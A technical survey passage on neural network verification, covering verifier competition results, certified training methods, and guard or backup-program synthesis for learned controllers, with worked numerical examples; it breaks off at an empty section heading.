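A layer of 1,000 ReLUs has 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three or more. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) therefore compute joint constraints for only a small selection of ReLUs and give the rest separate bounds with adjustable slopes. They select the ReLUs with rules that other verifiers use to decide where to split, since those rules are designed to find ReLUs whose separate bounds are too loose. The final bounds are never looser than those of the initial single-neuron method.

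Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, an existing verifier, and tested local robustness on fully connected networks that recognize handwritten digits. Marabou solved 49% more queries than before and took 17% less time. They compared the method only with other settings of Marabou, on fairly simple networks, so the results do not show how it would rank against α,β-CROWN.

α,β-CROWN uses joint constraints too, in the form of cutting planes. A cutting plane is an inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but that some of the spurious points in the enclosure violate. The inequality for the diamond is an example. One of the program's components, BICCOS, infers cutting planes from branch and bound itself, so that work on one part of the search can shorten the rest.

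### What verifiers solved in 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP gives the best comparison of these tools. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Teams submit their tools, and the organisers run them on cloud machines of equal cost, with either 64 virtual processors or fewer processors and one graphics processor. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for an incorrect answer. On each benchmark, a set of related instances, the organisers rescale the points so that the best tool gets 100.

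The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, so the highest possible score was 2,400. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025.

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |

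Vibecheck was a newcomer, and its developers wrote it with an AI coding assistant. PyRAT is an abstract interpreter based on zonotopes, which it combines with splitting.

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances. Almost a third of the total came from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with only 128 hidden units each, and the tool solved all 1,080 of those. On the other 23 benchmarks together it solved about 91%.

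SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, gives some idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for counterexamples, then tries linear bounds with fixed and optimised slopes, and never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the leaders, but proved only 544 properties. On the collision-avoidance networks it proved 54 properties, compared with 139 for α,β-CROWN. Some of the gap may be because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

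The properties varied as much as the networks. Many were local robustness properties of image classifiers. Others limited the errors of networks that look up database records, required predicted power grid settings to stay within physical limits, or required a controller to keep a system stable. The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
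|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

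Checking the collision-avoidance networks is now routine. Some of their properties originally took days to check, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them.

VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, has 138 million parameters. The 18 properties to be proved for it allow changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, and Vibecheck proved 16. These proofs cover only small regions around particular images.

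The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 VGG-16 properties, but none of the 68 true properties of the quadrotor network, which has 275 parameters. The shape and size of the input region matter, as does the number of ReLUs that are unstable in it. The Relusplitter benchmark isolates the effect of instability by rewriting a network to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 of these instances, while SuperSimple solved 52.

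The organisers scale each benchmark's scores so that the best tool receives 100, even if it leaves many instances unsolved. On the traffic sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN received 100 although no tool proved any property. It also received 100 on a new benchmark of hard robustness questions, where it solved 38 of 60 instances.

The proportion of proofs also does not measure how robust the networks are. The proposers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks made the competition harder by removing images for which plain CROWN could already prove robustness. The 127 proofs out of 200 on CIFAR-100 therefore understate the share of all test images for which a proof is possible.

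### Running the analysis on larger networks

Branch and bound repeats the same analysis on thousands of smaller regions, so any saving in a single run is repeated thousands of times. Singh and colleagues ran DeepPoly on ResNet50 and VGG-16 with a system called Scepter, which is fast because it separates two kinds of work that earlier programs mixed.

A small convolutional network shows the difference. It has seven inputs, a convolution whose filter covers three neighbouring values, a layer of ReLUs, and a second convolution of the same width that produces three outputs. Back-substitution first expresses each output in terms of three ReLUs. Each ReLU depends on a window of three inputs, and the windows overlap, so each output depends on five neighbouring inputs. The architecture alone determines which five inputs these are, but their coefficients depend on the trained weights and the bounds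 for the ReLUs, so the coefficients change from one region to the next.

In a general implementation, the main processor determines which blocks of coefficients to multiply and how to store the result, and the graphics processor does the arithmetic. Singh and colleagues call the first kind of work structural and the second numerical. The two processors often wait for each other, and the program repeats the structural work on every run. Scepter does this work once for each architecture and generates a program that contains only the numerical work. Engineers can reuse this program after retraining the network or to analyse a different input region.

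One obstacle was that DeepPoly normally uses the coefficients to determine what to substitute next, since a unit with coefficient zero needs no substitution. Scepter follows the network's connections instead. This adds some unnecessary substitutions, but they multiply by zero and leave the bounds unchanged. Because the whole sequence of operations is known in advance, a compiler can merge steps, and the program can process groups of units separately to free memory sooner.

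Singh and colleagues tested eight analyses on 44 networks. They built Scepter on a general system called Neuton. On graphics processors, Scepter was on average 11.9 to 44.4 times as fast as Neuton, depending on the analysis, and its peak memory use was lower by a factor of 2.6. For DeepPoly, it was 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, the library that computes the bounds in α,β-CROWN. These averages cover only networks that both systems could finish, so they leave out those on which only Scepter succeeded.

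An analysis can finish without proving the property, because its bounds can still be too loose. Singh and colleagues tested Scepter's usefulness more directly by running the same input-splitting procedure with Scepter and with auto_LiRPA. With a limit of 25 seconds per property, the Scepter version proved 68 properties on which the auto_LiRPA version ran out of time.

Claims about size also need care, because some authors count neurons and others count parameters. A filter with nine weights that slides over an image of 100 by 100 pixels can produce 10,000 neurons, while a fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, the figure used in the competition, and 13.6 million neurons, the figure used in the Scepter experiments. The number of neurons is usually a better indication of how much work the analysis requires, because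 it has to bound every neuron.

### Two aircraft applications

Engineers sometimes train a small network, called a surrogate, to replace a calculation that takes too much time or computing power to run on board. In *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, Urban considers a surrogate that helps warn pilots when an aircraft might overrun the runway. The network estimates the braking distance from the aircraft's weight and speed, the temperature, altitude and wind, and the runway's slope. The system then recommends landing or going around for another attempt.

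Her slides work through a toy version with four hidden layers of three units, in which the runway length is 2,500 and every input lies between −1 and 1. The property is that the system recommends landing for all these inputs, so the estimated distance D must stay below 2,500. On these inputs, two units p and q in the last hidden layer determine the estimate:

D = 2.278p + 16.663q

Interval analysis gives upper bounds of 1,054 for p and 191 for q, and therefore 5,586 for D, which exceeds the limit and raises an alarm. The alarm is false, because the largest estimate the network can produce is about 1,864. The term with p contributes at most 2,401, which is within the limit, and q is zero on the input that makes p largest. As in the two-input example, intervals fail because they don't record how the units are related. Urban next uses a domain that stores a symbolic expression alongside each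 interval, which preserves some of that relation.

The competition includes a larger aviation example with definite results. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, supplied three convolutional networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical part from a series of sensor readings. Airlines could use these estimates to replace a part when its condition requires it instead of on a fixed schedule.

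The engineers wrote three kinds of property. A robustness property limits how far the estimate may move when between 2 and 16 of the readings change by 5% to 40%. A monotonicity property concerns the direction the estimate moves when readings shift by 5% to 20%. The third kind requires the estimate to be in an expected range whenever the inputs are in given ranges.

Seven tools settled all 62 instances and agreed on the totals, with 45 properties proved and 17 violated. Each violation comes with a specific set of readings on which the network breaks the requirement, and the engineers can use these readings to retrain the network or reconsider the requirement. The robustness and monotonicity proofs hold only around test points that a script picked at random, so they do not cover every reading the sensors could produce in flight.

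## Training networks so that the bounds prove them safe

The second view of assurance is that developers should train a network so that its safety can be proved, instead of handing a finished one to a verifier. Ordinary training adjusts the weights only to fit the examples, so it doesn't favour weights that let an analyst tightly bound the network's outputs.

Training a network to resist attacks does not by itself make it easy to verify. At every step, adversarial training searches the region around each training example for an input with a high loss, then trains the network on that input. De Palma (2026) tested a network trained this way in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. The test images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and each colour value could change by up to 2/255 of its range. The network classified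 88.2% of the test images correctly and still got 73.3% right under a strong suite of attacks. Yet branch and bound, with up to ten minutes per image, proved robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500 images. A network of the same architecture trained to be provable was about as accurate under attack, at 70.7%, and scored 81.6% on ordinary images, but the verifier proved robustness for 64.4% of the same 500.

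### Putting the bounds into the loss

Certified training minimises a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss. The two-input network of the earlier sections shows how this works once it has an adjustable weight w:

a = x₁ + wx₂

b = x₁ − wx₂

y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

Until now w was 1. The specification is still that y never exceeds 2.5 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. For w between 0 and 1, intervals put a and b between −(1 + w) and 1 + w, so their upper bound on y is 2(1 + w). Take as the loss the amount by which this bound exceeds the limit:

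loss = max(0, 2(1 + w) − 2.5) = max(0, 2w − 0.5)

At w = 1 the loss is 1.5, and its derivative with respect to w is 2. Gradient descent therefore lowers w to 0.25, where the loss is zero. A loss of zero proves the network safe, because the upper bound is then exactly 2.5.

The training has made it possible to prove the network safe with intervals, but the network is no safer than before, since the true maximum of y is 2 for every w from 0 to 1. Adversarial training would have left w at 1, because the limit is 2.5 and no attack can find an output above 2. The training has also lowered the output at the input (0, 1) from 1 to 0.25, so the network is now less accurate if the task called for 1 there.

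For a classifier, the specification is usually local robustness. Let sᵢ be the network's score for class i and t the true class. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is

L = log(1 + Σ exp(sᵢ − sₜ)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. For each wrong class, interval propagation gives a lower bound mᵢ on sₜ − sᵢ over the whole region. Since L grows with every difference sᵢ − sₜ, putting in the worst value of each gives

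worst-case L ≤ log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)).

Suppose there are two classes and the true one leads by 2 on the unchanged image, which gives an ordinary loss of 0.13. If the bounds guarantee only mᵢ = −1 over the region, the certified loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the network to raise mᵢ. Once every mᵢ is positive, the intervals have proved the image robust. Interval propagation consists of matrix products, absolute values and maxima, so the software that differentiates the network can also differentiate the bounds. Singh and colleagues require in general that the verifier's computations be differentiable and suit graphics processors, because training calls the verifier at every step.

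Two lines of work started this in 2018. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev built DiffAI, which trains a network on the output of a differentiable abstract interpreter. Gowal and colleagues showed that plain intervals could train competitive networks if the schedule was right, and their method, interval bound propagation or IBP, became the standard one. They had to enlarge the region gradually, over hundreds of passes through the training data. Meanwhile they shifted the weight κ from 1 to 0 in

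κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (certified loss).

### Mixing bounds with attacks

A classifier that gives the same answer for every input is perfectly robust, and useless. Singh and colleagues use this example to show how safety and accuracy can conflict, and a loose bound sharpens the conflict by penalising the network for behaviour it does not have. Later methods therefore combine the certified loss with the adversarial one. The true worst-case loss lies between them:

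L_adv ≤ worst-case L ≤ L_cert

The attack may miss the worst input, so L_adv can be too low, while L_cert can be too high because the intervals include impossible outputs. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes a weighted average:

α · L_cert + (1 − α) · L_adv

This average need not be an upper bound, so a low value does not prove the network safe. Branch and bound provides the proof after training. In De Palma's 2026 experiments on CIFAR-10, the best α was only 0.004 with changes of 2/255 and 0.5 with changes of 8/255. Even a small α can give L_cert substantial influence, because L_cert can be much larger than L_adv.

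SABR, from 2023, reaches a similar compromise by running the attack first and then propagating intervals only from a small box around the input that the attack found. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network partly to match the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher, such as the 88.2% network above. Certified training can also reduce the number of unstable ReLUs, as *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) notes, which leaves branch and bound fewer cases to split during later verification.

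### Accuracies reported in 2025 and 2026

Researchers report two figures for each network. Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images it classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves that the correct answer holds throughout the region. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched for good settings of the main methods across the whole trade-off between the two accuracies. The table compares some of their networks with De Palma's and with those of CTBench, a 2025 benchmark by Mao and colleagues. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and larger images than CIFAR-10.

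| Images and allowed change | Method | Reported by | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | CTBench | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.55% | 64.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | CTBench | 54.28% | 35.41% |
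| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | De Palma | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | CTBench | 35.97% | 27.73% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 42.10% | 27.42% |
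| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | De Palma | 43.78% | 27.88% |

These may not be the highest figures of 2026. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) claims new best certified accuracies on several benchmarks. Its method trains the network to match a teacher's output probabilities instead of the teacher's features.

Even with changes of 2/255, more than a third of the CIFAR-10 test images get a wrong answer or no proof. At 8/255, the methods have hardly improved. Plain IBP, the oldest in the table, comes within 0.2 percentage points of the best certified accuracy there when properly tuned, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger changes has stalled. In De Palma's comparison, SortNet achieves the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, 40.39%, using a specialised architecture whose outputs cannot change by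 more than its inputs do. He suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation with changes this large.

The figures are also somewhat too high because both papers, as is customary in the field, chose their settings using results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 search with settings chosen on separate images, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method. Checking the networks also takes a long time. Verifying the MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the comparison unchanged. The choice of architecture has been narrow too. According to *Position* (2025), a critique of certified robustness, bound-based training has only recently begun to work with activation functions other than ReLU.

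### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

One would expect training with tighter bounds to produce better networks. In the example with the weight w, linear bounds give y ≤ 2 + w, which meets the limit of 2.5 at w = 0.5. Training with these bounds could stop at w = 0.5 instead of 0.25, so the output at (0, 1) would keep half of its original value instead of a quarter.

In 2022, Jovanović and colleagues reported the reverse: networks trained with tighter relaxations often had lower certified accuracy than networks trained with intervals. They examined two properties of the loss as possible causes, its continuity and its sensitivity to the weights.

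DeepPoly's choice of slope can make a tight bound discontinuous. Let w be 1 again, add a constant k to b, and consider the upper bound on ReLU(a) − ReLU(b). When k ≤ 0, DeepPoly uses a lower line of slope 0 for ReLU(b), and the bound is 2. As soon as k is positive, it switches to slope 1, and the bound jumps to 3 − k. At k = 0.01 the bound is 2.99, and gradient descent would increase k to reduce it, although decreasing k by 0.01 would lower the bound to 2. Intervals give 2 on both sides of the switch.

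Sensitivity is how erratically the loss responds to a step in the weights. An interval bound is linear in any single weight as long as no sign changes. A linear relaxation contains slopes such as u/(u − l), where u and l depend on all the earlier weights, so the loss can curve sharply and the gradient may predict the effect of a step poorly. If this explanation is right, smoothing the loss should make it workable to train with the tighter relaxations. Balauca and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gaussian smoothing does so.

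Another explanation, from Mao and colleagues, is that interval training changes the network so that interval bounds on it become tighter. For two affine layers with no ReLU between them and input radii r, the true output radii are |W₂W₁|r, while intervals give |W₂||W₁|r. The two are equal when the paths from an input to an output never cancel. In the example, x₂ reaches y with weight w along one path and −w along the other, and training removed most of the discrepancy by shrinking w. Melis and colleagues report that Mao and colleagues found this tightening with IBP training but not with training that uses other relaxations.

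Tighter bounds can sometimes train better networks than intervals alone, though. CROWN-IBP computes interval bounds for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds for the output. With careful tuning on CIFAR-10, for input changes of up to 2/255, it reached 76.78% ordinary and 59.86% certified accuracy, compared with 71.40% and 55.54% for a tuned IBP network. Kaulen and colleagues found that it did best at 2/255 when it kept some weight on the linear bounds to the end of training, but at 8/255 it had to shift almost entirely to intervals. Some of the early evidence against tighter bounds may therefore reflect poor tuning, but intervals still have an advantage for large input changes after careful tuning.

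### What interval-provable networks can compute

Since intervals lose so much information, a network that they can analyse might seem too restricted to be useful. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that it need not be. For every continuous function f on a bounded box and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network with the following property. On any smaller box B, interval analysis of the network gives a range [l, u] with

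|l − min f| ≤ δ and |u − max f| ≤ δ,

where the minimum and maximum are taken over B.

The absolute value |x| for x between −1 and 1 gives an idea of how this is possible. The obvious network is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for which intervals give [0, 2] although the true range is [0, 1]. But the network

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

computes the same function there. The innermost sum again lies in [0, 2], so the outer ReLU's input lies in [−1, 1]. That ReLU cuts off the negative part, and the result is [0, 1], which is exact. The precision of the analysis thus depends on how a network computes a function as well as on which function it computes.

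Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that for some simple functions, no ReLU network allows an exact interval analysis on every region. The absolute value illustrates this. On [−t, t], the second network's upper bound is 1 or 2t, whichever is smaller, while the true maximum is t. For positive t, the bound is exact only at t = 1. With a single hidden layer, the bound can never be exact. Each hidden unit only rises or only falls as x increases, so it cannot take the value that raises the output most at both −t and t unless it is constant in between. More layers can remove the excess, but any one network gives an exact bound for only finitely many values of t.

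The theorems are compatible because the 2020 one allows an error of δ and the 2021 one allows none. Most specifications leave some slack, as when the true maximum is 2 and the limit is 2.5, so an almost exact analysis is enough to prove them. The 2021 result therefore leaves open whether interval training works on practical tasks. So does the 2020 result, because the network it proves to exist may be too large to use, and gradient descent may not find it from a finite set of examples. Even so, the 2020 result means that the low certified accuracies at 8/255 cannot be due to intervals alone.

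### Training a controller through its proof

A controller needs a guarantee over a whole run. Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, extended the idea of a certified loss to this setting in a tool called VEL. It trains a short program instead of a network. One of the programs steers an oscillator with two state variables:

if 28.33x₁ + 4.23x₂ + 4.16 ≥ 0, apply 6.79x₁ − 8.56x₂ + 0.35; otherwise apply 11.01x₁ − 13.50x₂ + 8.71.

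VEL makes such a program differentiable by replacing the hard switch with a smooth blend of the two formulas, and it verifies the blended version.

The oscillator has to reach a small target region within 120 control steps and avoid an obstacle on the way. Reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error in simulation, produced a program that reached the target in extensive tests. To verify the program, VEL computes a sequence of enclosures that contain every state the controller and the oscillator can reach together, including the states between control steps, which the simulated training never samples. The proof failed because the enclosures kept growing and the last one extended beyond the target. A conventional counterexample would not have helped, since the problem may have been the approximation and not the controller.

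VEL turns this failure into a loss. A condition A·s ≤ b on a state s has the loss max(0, A·s − b). VEL takes the largest loss when several conditions must all hold, and the smallest when any one of them is enough. The loss of an enclosure is the largest loss of any state in a box around it. The loss of the whole run is the largest safety loss at any step or the distance by which the last enclosure misses the target, whichever is greater. If this loss is zero, the specification holds for every starting state considered.

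The analyzer that computes the enclosures is not differentiable, so VEL estimates the gradient. It shifts the program's parameters θ by a small random amount in opposite directions, runs the analysis on both versions and compares the losses. With N random directions ωₖ and a small step ν, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ [loss(θ + νωₖ) − loss(θ − νωₖ)]/ν · ωₖ.

VEL then moves θ against this gradient and repeats the analysis. The updates can repair unsafe behaviour and also steer the program towards behaviour that the analyzer bounds more tightly.

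Wang and Zhu tested VEL on 14 control problems, including adaptive cruise control, a quadrotor and a pole balanced on a cart, and it produced a verified program for each. Seven of the programs from reinforcement learning passed verification right away. The other seven needed the training loop, which took from 2 seconds to a little over 3 minutes, including verification. The oscillator took 26 seconds. For comparison, Wang and Zhu trained neural controllers on the same problems and gave them to two existing verifiers. At least one verifier succeeded on ten of the 14 problems. On the problem of a cart attached to a spring, one verifier ran for more than 13,000 seconds and returned enclosures too loose to use.

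Each program's proof assumes that the differential equations describe the real system correctly. Most of the proofs cover only a small set of starting states. For example, the oscillator's two variables may each vary by only 0.02 at the start. VEL can also settle at a loss above zero, in which case it produces no proof, although this did not happen on the 14 problems. Wang and Zhu argue that a controller built this way needs no guard because it has already been proved safe. The controllers are programs rather than neural networks because checking even a small network at every training step would have taken too long.

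## Synthesising a guard program around an unverified network

In the third view of assurance, the network itself might never be verified. Engineers instead prove that a small backup program is safe, and a guard lets the network control the system as long as the backup program could still take over.

A system with one state variable x shows why this can be easier than verifying the network. At each step the controller chooses an action u, and a disturbance d moves the state by up to 0.5 in either direction:

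x′ = x + u + d, with |d| ≤ 0.5

The system starts between −3 and 3 and is safe while |x| ≤ 10. The backup program is u = −0.1x, which always steers towards zero. It gives x′ = 0.9x + d, so

|x′| ≤ 0.9|x| + 0.5.

The set |x| ≤ r is an inductive invariant under this program if 0.9r + 0.5 ≤ r, which holds for every r of 5 or more. Both |x| ≤ 8 and |x| ≤ 10 are therefore invariants, with a step from inside the first ending within 7.7 of zero and a step from inside the second ending within 9.5. This proves the program safe for runs of any length without using any property of the network.

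A guard with invariant |x| ≤ r accepts an action u if |x + u| ≤ r − 0.5, so a larger invariant makes the guard more permissive. Suppose that x = 7.5 and the network proposes u = 0.4. The next state will lie between 7.4 and 8.4. A guard with invariant |x| ≤ 8 overrides the action and applies −0.75 instead, because 8.4 is outside the invariant. A guard with invariant |x| ≤ 10 lets the action pass. Both guards keep the system safe forever, but the first guard's override was unnecessary, since the backup program could have kept the system within 10 even from 8.4.

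Both guards work without access to the network's weights, so engineers can also guard a network whose vendor keeps the weights secret, as vendors do with many of the models inside software agents. Engineers still need a backup program, an invariant large enough to be useful, and a model that predicts the next state.

### Guards from temporal logic

For a system with finitely many states, an algorithm can compute the largest invariant. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) used this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* to guard agents during and after learning. They write the specification in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as G ("at every step") and X ("at the next step").

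One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and to limit wear the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, part of the specification is

G(level < 100)

G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

The second formula requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for two more seconds.

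The engineers also supply an abstraction of the environment, a coarse model with finitely many states. In this example, between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the valve is open. The algorithm treats control as a game between the environment and the agent. The environment chooses any water level that the abstraction allows, the agent chooses a valve setting, and the agent loses if it ever breaks the specification. To find the states from which the agent can ensure it never loses, the algorithm starts with all safe states and repeatedly deletes those from which the environment can force the game out of the remaining set, until there are none left to delete. The states that remain are called the winning region, and the guard allows only actions that keep the system inside it.

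The game for the tank has 602 states, and the synthesis took less than a second. The resulting guard forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. If the valve opened at 94 litres, it would have to stay open for three seconds, and 6 litres might flow in while nothing flowed out. A guard that checked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at 94 litres and then have no legal way to prevent an overflow.

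Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a guard interferes as little as its abstraction allows. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. It can still block safe actions if the abstraction is too cautious. If the real inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres would be harmless, but the guard would still block it.

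A guard can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. In most of the experiments, guarded agents learned faster than unguarded ones. A simulated car never hit a wall with the guard, while the unguarded car was still crashing at the end of training. But if the guard replaces unsafe actions during training, the agent may never learn to avoid them, so the guard has to stay on afterwards.

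The method works less well for systems with many continuous variables. Dividing each of 16 variables into only ten intervals gives 10¹⁶ combinations, far too many to process one at a time.

### Replacing the network with a tree or a program

Another way to get a controller that a solver can check is to copy the network's behaviour into a simpler form. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) extracts decision trees with an algorithm called VIPER. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state. Training a tree directly by reinforcement learning is difficult, and an earlier method failed even to balance a pole on a cart. VIPER therefore trains a network first and uses it as an oracle, which the algorithm can query for the network's action in any state.

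Recording only the network's own runs would not be enough, because the tree's mistakes can lead to states that the network never visits. VIPER simulates the current tree, looks up the network's action in every state the tree reaches, adds these examples to the data and trains a new tree. It also gives more weight to states where a mistake would be expensive:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the total reward that the network would collect from state s. Q(s, a) is the total if the controller took action a first and then followed the network, and the minimum is over all actions. For example, if the network would collect 100 from each of two states, and the worst action reduces this to 99 in one and 10 in the other, the weights are 1 and 90, so VIPER samples the more dangerous state 90 times as often. The resulting trees were about a tenth the size of those from the standard imitation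 method. They had fewer than 1,000 nodes each and earned perfect rewards on the pole-balancing task, Atari Pong and a simplified version of Pong.

A tree is easier to verify than a network because it divides the states into regions, each with a single action. In the simplified Pong, the ball and paddle also move in straight lines between bounces, so a standard solver can reason about the whole game. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, which implies that the player never loses. The solver found a counterexample, which they removed by making the paddle slightly longer, without changing the controller.

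Their other proofs are weaker. The proof that the pole stays up covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. For Atari Pong, they had no model of the game's dynamics, so they could verify robustness but not that the tree never loses. VIPER also works only with a finite set of actions, as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, and its deeper trees are hard for people to follow.

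*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) extracts programs instead of trees, which allows continuous actions such as steering angles. Its framework, PIRL, starts from a sketch written by an engineer. For a simulated racing car, the sketch specified a program that switches between PID controllers, which combine the current error, its recent sum and its rate of change. A search then filled in the switching conditions and constants. The resulting acceleration program reads only two of the 29 available sensors. It targets an engine-speed reading of 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise.

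The extracted programs completed laps and drove more smoothly than the network. They also tolerated more sensor noise and transferred better to tracks not used in training. However, Verma and colleagues concede that the programs did not perform as well as the network. This is the main objection to replacing a network, so later work leaves the network in control and uses the program only as a backup.

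### Synthesising a program and its invariant

A backup program has to be safe, but it does not have to be good at the task. Zhu and colleagues therefore expected very simple programs to be enough. One of their examples is a pendulum that must stay upright. Its state is the angle η and the angular velocity ω, which both start between −20 and 20 degrees, and the system is unsafe if either reaches 90. The sketch is

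action = θ₁η + θ₂ω,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers to find.

As on the steering task, a random search adjusts these numbers to imitate the network, with a large penalty for unsafe states. It starts with both at zero and, like VEL, compares small changes in opposite directions. For the pendulum it arrived at

action = −12.05η − 5.87ω,

which pushes against the lean and against the direction of movement.

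Even a simple program can be hard to find without a trained network to imitate. Zhu and colleagues tried to train a linear program directly on a version of the pendulum with actions limited to between −1 and 1. Neither reinforcement learning nor random search found a safe program, despite much tuning. The synthesiser quickly found one by imitating a trained network.

The next step is to prove the program safe. The verifier looks for a polynomial E, called a barrier certificate, that satisfies three conditions:

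- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s.
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s′.

The states with E(s) ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant. The user chooses only the polynomial's maximum degree, and a solver searches for the coefficients.

In the one-dimensional example without the disturbance, E(x) = x² − 64 meets all three conditions. The backup program gives x′ = 0.9x, so each step lowers E by 0.19x². But the third condition is stricter than necessary for an invariant. If the disturbance pushes the system from 0 to 0.5, E rises from −64 to −63.75. This violates the condition, even though |x| ≤ 8 is still an invariant.

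### Counterexamples that divide the starting states

A single linear program may not be provably safe from every starting state. Zhu and colleagues handle this with a form of counterexample-guided synthesis in which a counterexample is a starting state that no proof covers yet. The loop works as follows:

1. Pick a starting state that no invariant covers.
2. Synthesise a program for the region around it, which at first includes all the starting states, and look for an invariant.
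3. If there is no proof, halve the region's radius and repeat step 2.
4. If there is a proof, store the program with its invariant and return to step 1.

The loop ends when the stored invariants together contain every starting state.

They illustrate this with the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a spring that stiffens as it stretches:

ẋ = y

ẏ = −0.6y − x − x³ + a

The dots denote rates of change, and a is the control action. The system starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and both variables must stay between −5 and 5. The loop first picked the state (−0.46, −0.36) and found the program 0.39x − 1.41y with an invariant I₁. This invariant does not contain the starting state (2.249, 2), so that state became the next counterexample. From there the loop found the program 0.88x − 2.34y, with an invariant I₂ that covers the remaining starting states. The finished backup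 program is

if s is in I₁, apply 0.39x − 1.41y; otherwise, if s is in I₂, apply 0.88x − 2.34y.

The combination has a proof that covers all the starting states, although neither formula does on its own. Each formula keeps the system inside its own invariant, so the system never leaves the union of the two.

If every attempt fails as the region shrinks, the network may be unsafe from that starting state, or the sketch may be too simple. The region can also keep shrinking forever, so the loop isn't guaranteed to finish, although it did on all 15 benchmarks.

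### Interventions and lost performance

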